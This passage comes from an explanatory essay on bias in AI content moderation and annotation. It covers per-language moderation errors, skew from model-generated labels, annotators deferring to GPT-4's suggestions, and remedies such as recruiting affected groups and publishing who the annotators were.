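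Language matters too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on 11 languages. The harmless test cases looked like hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives the results for Qwen3Guard 8B, a moderation model released in 2025.

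| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| German | 31% | 16% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% |

The model flagged so little in Hindi that it missed most of the hate and wrongly flagged fewer harmless cases than in any other language tested. It would therefore seem to treat Hindi speakers best if wrongful flags were the only measure.

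The French results show another way a model can resemble annotators without serving people well. The native-speaking annotators labelled as hateful 55% of the French cases that the experts who wrote the test considered harmless. A model that matched the annotators perfectly would flag the same 55%.

### Research based on model labels

Researchers who replace human labels with a model's can reach the wrong conclusion even when they only want to compare two places. Suppose a second forum also has 1,000 comments, but with 100 pet names and 200 accent jokes. By the second group's standard, 30% of comments on the first forum and 20% on the second are abusive. If the model flags each kind of comment at the same rate as before, with the threshold at 3, it flags 20% on the first forum and 27% on the second. Researchers using its labels would conclude that the second forum is more abusive, which is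 the first group's ranking. Collecting more comments would not change that result.

Correcting the model's average with some human ratings, as is usually done, can also work for groups with different views. Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) correct each group's average separately. They first collect ratings from people chosen at random. They then train a program to predict, from annotators' demographics, whose ratings the model will get most wrong, and collect more ratings from those groups. To keep this from distorting the result, they give less weight to ratings from people who were more likely to be asked.

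With GPT-5.2 estimating politeness ratings, the method collected about 12 ratings from people aged 50 and over, compared with 9 under random selection. The average error for that group was 11.2 percentage points, down from 13.6 under random selection. But the average error across the three age groups was higher, at 7.1 points compared with 6.4. The method collected fewer ratings from groups that the model already predicted well, so their estimates got worse. A researcher has to decide whether improving the estimate for the group with the largest error is worth making the others less accurate.

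### Annotators who see the model's suggestions

Many projects try to avoid these problems by having people review a model's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this approach with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted.

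| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's F1 score rose by 0.32 although its labels had not changed. The people who supplied the gold labels had given answers closer to GPT-4's, so the test partly compared GPT-4 with itself. Llama 3.1 70B's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when measured against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

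The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's findings. The majority found four excerpts in which someone based their decision about vaccination on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions in plain text. A health department might reasonably respond to the second figure by publishing more statistics.

Some of the new labels may have been better. Choosing among 20 labels is hard, and a suggestion may remind people of one they had overlooked. The workers reported understanding the task better, and they failed simple checks no more often than before. But the experiment had no independent expert labels, so it can't separate useful reminders from deference to the suggestions. Specialists might also resist suggestions more than crowd workers do.

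Showing annotators a model's labels also makes their agreement a poor sign of quality. Five workers unanimously agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen them, and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. If a forum recruits women to judge "Calm down, love" but first shows them that the model labeled it "inoffensive", they could become less likely to disagree.

### Estimates in place of people

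The best argument for using models on behalf of under-served groups is that the alternative is often no information. Santy and colleagues needed over a year to collect 16,299 volunteer annotations. Only 346 came from people who had lived longest in Latin America, and 65 from Pacific Islanders and Native Australians. A small forum can't run such a project, but it can ask a model how a group would probably judge a comment and get an answer in seconds. Amin and colleagues' toxicity experiment suggests that one such estimate can be as accurate as several women's own labels. Using a model also spares people from reading abuse aimed at them.

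This argument is weakest for the groups that need it most. Models' estimates tend to get worse as groups get smaller, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group can move its answers further from that group's. Researchers can only find out how accurate the estimates are by asking members of the group, which the forum hoped to avoid. They can check a model against thousands of ratings from women in the United States, but Santy and colleagues' 65 ratings from Pacific Islanders would hardly be enough.

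Even a perfect estimate would not give a group a say. An accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election, because voters can change their minds, reject the options and remove the winner. Likewise, annotators can tell a forum that its question is badly worded or that it has missed a kind of abuse, whereas a model that predicts their ratings is limited to the forum's original question.

Whether this matters depends on what the ratings are for. If a forum only wants to find comments that might need attention, it can search cheaply with a model's estimates and have people from the group judge the results. If the ratings decide what the group's members may post or must put up with, the estimates replace a decision that members had some claim to take part in. A forum could spend some of the money it saves by using estimates on asking people about the comments where the model is least reliable,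 much as Mehrotra and colleagues' method does.

### Products presented as neutral

Murray-Rust and colleagues describe developers' usual account of their models as speech from nowhere, in which the model is an even-handed instrument with no position, apart from some bias that further work will reduce. They argue that people already believe models more than they should, partly because machines seem objective, models write as if someone were speaking, and the companies behind them are prestigious.

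A firm that presents its model as impartial benefits because it can sell the same product to customers who disagree with one another, and it doesn't have to defend a choice it never admits to making. A forum that buys the product can tell an angry user that an impartial system made the decision. People whose views match the model's also benefit, because their standard is treated as neutral and nobody asks them to justify it.

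People who want to object to a moderation tool's decisions lose out when the tool is described as neutral. Santy and colleagues give the example of "presstitute", an insult used in India that a toxicity detector designed around American English can miss. If a forum says that its tool follows a standard based mostly on American comments, an Indian journalist can argue that the standard doesn't suit Indian users. If the forum calls the tool neutral, she first has to prove that someone chose a standard. Disagreement between competing systems would help her, because two products that give the same post opposite labels can't both be applying the only reasonable standard.

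A firm's claim that its model is neutral can still be useful to the public if the firm defines neutrality. Without a definition, outsiders can't check the claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias each set out a standard that outsiders can criticise and compare with the models' behaviour. Jury learning goes further by requiring whoever runs the system to state whose judgements count.

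### Remedies and their costs

Recruiting annotators from the affected groups is the most direct remedy. They know things that other annotators don't, as with the reclaimed slurs, but a few recruits can't speak for everyone. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study mostly agreed on whether a text sounded like a native speaker's, but their agreement on whether it reinforced a stereotype was no better than chance. A project therefore needs enough people from each group to show where its members disagree, and a way of combining labels that doesn't let other annotators simply outvote them. Because the work requires members of a minority to read attacks on themselves, the project should also pay them properly and let them stop.

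Adding more of a group's writing to the training text also has risks. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with African American features were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some of these texts came from companies' social media accounts. A model trained on more of this text might learn a caricature of the dialect. Private conversations would represent the dialect more accurately, but collecting them could expose the personal information of speakers who hadn't agreed to it.

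Reporting results by group takes fewer test cases than it might seem, provided that people from each group can be found. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety systems, calculated how many this takes. If every group has a true error rate of 10%, a test with ten groups and 100 cases per group will show an average gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and worst results by chance. Detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher than the others' takes about 200 cases per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

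The smaller test needs 200 harmless cases and 200 abusive ones for each group, because mistakes on the two kinds of case harm different people. With ten groups and five labels per case, that makes 20,000 labels. POPQUORN's annotators typically rated 50 comments in 13 minutes. At that pace, the labels would take under 90 hours of paid work, which any large firm could afford. Santy and colleagues' volunteers, who together gave about 38 annotations a day, would have needed almost a year and a half. The larger test would take four times as long. Firms would also have to collect sensitive information about annotators, and the published results might identify someone in a small group.

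Publishing whose labels a developer used takes even less work, since the developer often has the records already. A list of annotators' ages and races would not be enough, because demographics predict individual judgements poorly. Sabadin and colleagues also want developers to state how annotators were connected to the community and how the project settled disagreements. Developers should also publish the annotators' instructions, which can exclude a view before anyone labels anything. Firms may object that competitors would copy their guidelines, and that people could use the details to evade moderation.

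Publication does not change any labels by itself. The woman who received "Calm down, love" would still see the comment on the forum, but she could find out that, say, seven of the ten annotators came from places where the phrase is friendly. She could then ask the forum to recruit a different panel, and the forum would have to give her a reason if it refused.
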